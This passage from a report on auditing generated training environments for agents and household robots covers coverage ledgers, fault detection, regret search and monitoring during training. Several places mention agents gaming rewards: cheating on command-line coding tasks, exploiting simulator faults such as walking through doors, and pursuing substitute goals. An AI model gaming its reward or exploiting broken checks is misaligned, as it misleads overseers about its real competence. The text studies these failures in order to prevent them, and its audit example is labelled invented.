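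The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes other ways to measure variety. Some developers convert descriptions of worlds into lists of numbers and check how much the lists differ, or group similar worlds together. These measures can reveal a collection full of near-copies, but a collection can score high even if none of its worlds contains a child. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) finds that most quality checks test whether a single world works, and instead studies how good a whole collection is for training.

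For training, a pair of values that occurs only once should not count as covered. Results from the games suggest that an agent may need a condition in 1%, 2% or 10% of its practice, depending on the task. If all 15,625 combinations in the household specification were equally common, any given pair of values would occur in 4% of episodes (single practice runs), and any given set of three in 0.8%. The percentages from the games do not indicate how much practice a robot needs, but they show that the auditor should record how often each pair occurs.

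The tag measure from driving can do this, since it requires n examples of everything. If a count is low, it makes sense to collect more worlds of that kind. But a high count doesn't give much reason to expect good performance, because Braat and colleagues found only a weak link between their measure of training coverage and a driving model's errors.

### Deciding which worlds may teach

*WM-Cov*'s ledger separates what a tester requested from what appeared and what was valid. The ledger is more important in training than in testing, but the developer has to apply it before the agent trains. A tester can throw out faulty simulations after running them, but if an agent has already trained in faulty worlds, deleting those worlds from the records doesn't remove their effects on the agent. The developer then has to go back to an earlier version of the agent or train it further in corrected worlds.

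Faulty worlds can be common. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tested websites that a language model had generated for training agents, and found that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. Simple automatic rules caught structural errors but missed many errors that made a task impossible. After up to three rounds of checking and repair, 90.7% of the tasks could be completed. Agents trained on the unrepaired sites did badly, largely because many of their failures came from broken sites and taught them nothing about their own mistakes.

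Hu and colleagues count coverage only for worlds that pass eight checks. In one check, 14 ways of cheating, such as submitting an empty file or copying the input, must all score zero. In another, two programs written independently to solve the task must produce identical results, or the world is rejected as ambiguous.

An auditor could adapt the cheating check to a generated home by scripting a robot to walk into closed doors and put cups down in mid-air. The check with two solvers has no equivalent in a generated home. Hu and colleagues create a complete hidden description of each world before building the task from it, so they always know the correct answer. A video generator has no separate description of where the cup is or whether the floor is slippery, so the auditor has to judge from the images and from what happens when the robot acts.

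Tests of automatic auditors suggest that this judgement is hard. For *WorldAuditBench*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted 213 faults in 3D worlds built with game engines. The faults included floating chairs, walls that the player can walk through, and objects that disappear when the player looks away. Five AI models explored the worlds and reported what was wrong.

| | Human auditors | Best AI model on each measure |
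|---|---|---|
| All faults | 83.4% | 42.3% |
| Visible faults of support, overlap or scale | 89.8% | 59.3% |
| Objects that change wrongly over time | 78.1% | 12.5% |

The models did worst on changes over time, and generated video is prone to this kind of error, as when the quality of OmniDreams' driving scenes declined within 20 seconds. The models were also told what type of fault to look for and shown an example, which would not happen in a real audit. Without this help, one model's success rate fell from 33.3% to 15.9% on a subset of the tasks. When a world contained three faults, the same model found all three in two of 42 attempts. Every world in the benchmark had a fault, so the results don't show how often the models would report one in a sound world.

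People did much better, but they had up to ten minutes per world, which is too long to spend on each of a million episodes. If an auditor checks 300 random episodes and finds no fault, the zero-event formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes are faulty. That could still be up to 10,000 in a million, and the share may grow if the agent learns that exploiting the fault earns reward.

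A training ledger also needs a label for sound worlds in which the agent received the wrong reward, and *WM-Cov* has no such label. In the SIMA 2 trial described earlier, an AI model scored each attempt, so the scores could be wrong. Such errors are easy to find in coding tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports an audit that found agents could cheat on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%).

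### An audit of the household robot

The results in this example are invented. The specification's 15,625 combinations contain 375 pairs of values, since there are 15 ways to choose two of its six attributes and 25 pairs of values for each choice. The developer asks a generator for homes that together include all 375 pairs, and the robot trains in those homes. The auditor then labels recordings of the training episodes.

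| | Pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 375 | |
| Appeared in at least one episode | 300 | 300 ÷ 375 = 0.80 |
| Appeared in at least one valid episode | 240 | 240 ÷ 300 = 0.80 |
| Valid coverage of the request | 240 | 240 ÷ 375 = 0.64 |

The two ratios of 0.80 multiply to exactly 0.64 because the auditor ignored conditions outside the specification.

The auditor next looks at which pairs are missing. Suppose the generator never made a room darker than 20 lux, never included a child and never put down a loose rug. Each missing value removes 25 pairs, but three pairs are counted twice because they contain two missing values, so the three values account for 72 of the 75 gaps. Although the score is 0.80, 7,625 of the 15,625 combinations, or 49%, include darkness, a child or a rug, and the robot has practised none of them.

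The 60 invalid pairs also have a pattern, since 44 of them involve wet floors or full cups. In the generated homes, wet floors are never slippery and full cups never spill. At most 4,800 combinations, or 31%, avoid all five missing or faulty values. The robot has practiced often on wet floors and learned that it can cross them at full speed. A tester would treat the faulty wet floors as missing evidence, but for the robot they are worse than no wet floors, because it might otherwise have slowed down for an unfamiliar surface.

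The developer now knows what to fix, which a single percentage would not have shown. The auditor still does not know several things.

The first is how much valid practice there was. One episode contains 15 pairs, so 25 well-chosen episodes could supply all 240 valid pairs, even if the robot trained on a million. If a bathroom with a wet patch appeared in 400 episodes and the floor was slippery in only one, that pair would count as valid. The auditor should therefore also report, for each pair,

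faulty share = training steps in faulty episodes ÷ all training steps with that pair

The labels are also uncertain. If the auditor used a program that caught 42.3% of faults, as the best model did in Jiang and colleagues' tests, there might be about 142 invalid pairs instead of the 60 found, and valid coverage would be about 0.42. This estimate is rough because it uses a rate from game-engine worlds with a single planted fault, but the labeling error could easily be larger than any difference the developer hopes to measure.

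The table also leaves out conditions that nobody listed. In these homes, the object the robot has to fetch might always be the only one on the table. The robot could then learn to take whatever is there, as the CoinRun agents learned to run to the end. The specification has no attribute for other nearby objects, so the robot might bring a glass when someone asks for a book even if every ratio is 1.00.

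Even a perfect table would describe only the worlds, not what the robot learned. To find that out, the developer has to test the robot, preferably in situations that separate the intended goal from likely substitutes, such as a tabletop with both a glass and a book.

### Searching for what nobody listed

The search for unknown unsafe situations has a close counterpart in training, and there the results are more encouraging than in driving. Instead of drawing worlds at random, the developer looks for worlds where the agent does badly compared with how well it could do. Researchers call the difference regret:

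regret = best possible score in this world − the agent's score

If an agent ignores the coin, a level with the coin in an unusual place has high regret, so a search for high regret will find that level even if nobody suspects that the coin's position matters. The agent then trains on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that, in theory, this kind of training rules out goal misgeneralisation if both the search and the training work almost perfectly. In their experiments, the methods greatly increased the number of levels that distinguished the two goals. In the game with cheese in a corner, they succeeded when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the goals, while random training needed 10%. The best search method succeeded in all three games at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

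That method used the true best score, which was available because a program solved each maze. Nobody can solve a generated home this way. The practical alternative, using the highest score the agent has ever achieved in that world, did worse. In the most complicated game, the most flexible search method did worse with this estimate than plain random training. Faults in a generated world could make the estimate even less reliable. If a robot once reached the kitchen quickly by passing through a closed door, its ordinary attempts would look poor by comparison, and the search would keep returning it to the faulty house.

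*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on AI agents for complex work, describes a simpler version. After each round of training, the developers sort the agent's failures into recurring kinds and request new worlds that target those weaknesses. The new worlds must pass the same checks as the old ones before training resumes.

In driving, fixing surprises one by one achieves little because of Koopman's heavy tail. Fixes can do more in training because an agent may generalise from them. Agents trained with coins in one-fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere. But the mouse in the maze needed far more variety, and no one can say beforehand whether a household robot's task will be more like the coins or the maze. The search also finds only what the generator can make, so if the generator never produces a child, searching for high regret won't find one.

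The verdict is that developers should use this search, combined with recordings from real homes to find conditions that the generator leaves out.

### Whether the worlds are good enough to learn from

Regulators judge a driving simulator by comparing a sample of its runs with track tests. A developer can make the same comparison for a household robot, for example by putting a real cup on a real wet floor. But the results apply to the behaviour that the developer compared, so they become outdated as training changes that behaviour. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, points out that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed agent reaches.

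*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan in an imperfect model. Let δ be the largest gap, over all situations and actions, between the model's probabilities for what happens next and the real ones. Let ε be the largest ranking error that the developer will tolerate, when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The safe horizon, in steps, is

H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

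When ε is 1, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A gap of 1% gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and a gap of 0.01% gives 101 steps. If the robot chose an action for every frame of a 24-frame-per-second world, those horizons would last about half a second and four seconds. A 30-second task, such as carrying a cup to another room, would take 720 steps and need a gap of about one in 500,000.

Shorter plans and fewer decisions per second would relax that requirement, and a longer horizon makes exploitation possible but not certain. The harder problem is that δ is the maximum error, which a developer who measures the average would miss. If the robot can always walk through one door in the generated world that is solid in reality, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps, however accurate the rest of the house is.

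A car's tester can therefore check the simulator on typical cut-ins, but the robot's developer should pick out the behaviour that scores unusually well in the generated homes and try that in a real room first. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to simulator training. One player improves the simulator while an opponent looks for the behaviour whose predicted value is furthest from its real value.

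Other developers keep updating the model with new experience. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, describes DayDreamer, in which physical robots collect data with their latest behaviour while the learned model and the robot's controller both keep training on it. This lets the model correct errors that the robot has started to exploit. However, the auditor must check each new version of the model, and the robot makes some of its mistakes in the real world.

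### What a safety case can claim

The structure of a safety case carries over, but a training audit can support only a small part of it. For the household robot, one branch might claim that the robot carries a full cup safely across a wet floor with an adult present. Evidence that it practised on thousands of realistic wet floors makes the claim more plausible, but tests are needed to show that the robot can do it.

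The training record matters unless the tests are independent of the training. If the developer tests the robot in homes from the same generator, the wet floors will not be slippery there either, and the robot will pass. The training audit shows which test results to distrust. The auditor can then ask for tests on real floors where the generator got the physics wrong, and accept tests on generated floors where it did not.

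Auditors of training worlds could also use the counter-hypotheses with which Glasmacher and colleagues test whether a scenario list is complete. For each task, an auditor could write down something else that may always have accompanied success, such as the object's colour, its place or its being alone on the table, then search the recordings for cases where either occurred without the other. Writing these hypotheses takes imagination, but an auditor who did so for CoinRun would find its empty cells before training started.

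### Monitoring during training

Carmakers monitor a car after its release, but developers of general agents have to start monitoring during training, because that is when the agent finds the faults in its environments. *Avalon-M1* reports that its developers audited the training environments before launch, but that "the real test came during training", when increasingly capable agents were trying to maximise reward. They continued the audit using the agents' runs and made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments. The report does not measure how much the agents had learned from the faults before they were fixed.

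This practice has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from coding tasks, where a reviewer can read exactly what an agent did. A sudden jump in scores for one kind of generated home would be a good reason to watch those episodes.

A home robot is harder to monitor in use than a car. The household specification forbids sending video out of the home, so the developer cannot collect recordings of near misses. The robot would have to detect and describe its own near misses, and it may not recognise the ones that matter most. Uber's test car never recognised the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, so a summary written by its software would not have mentioned a pedestrian.

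### What driving has that this case lacks

Driving engineers can compare their scenarios with recorded traffic, such as the highD recordings of German motorways, and adjust their tests to match how often each situation occurs. For the household robot, nobody has published how often a child is in the room while someone carries a full cup over a rug. The developer can weight every value equally, but then 3,125 of the 15,625 combinations would be set in a bathroom, and the robot probably won't spend a fifth of its time there. Without frequencies, the auditor also cannot turn the failure rate for each condition into an expected injury rate.

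Driving also has an agreed harm. People disagree about how to count near misses, but they accept that a crash is a failure, and police and insurers record many crashes. A household robot can injure a child, break a glass, ruin a document, or film something private, and these harms have no common scale. If a general agent also handles payments and email, each new tool adds more possible harms. In training, the reward often substitutes for an agreed harm, although it usually measures only whether the agent finished the task. A robot that frightens a toddler while delivering a cup would then receive the full reward unless someone had added a penalty for frightening the child.

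Before a car goes on sale, an approval authority can ask the carmaker for its test records and judge them against UN Regulation 185. No comparable process exists for the worlds used to train a general agent. Hu and colleagues designed their own checks, and the developers of *Avalon-M1* audited their own environments. Publishing the results helps, but the same people chose the attributes and decided which worlds were valid. An outside auditor of the household robot would need the prompts, the seeds, the generator version and recordings of the training episodes, including those the developer discarded.
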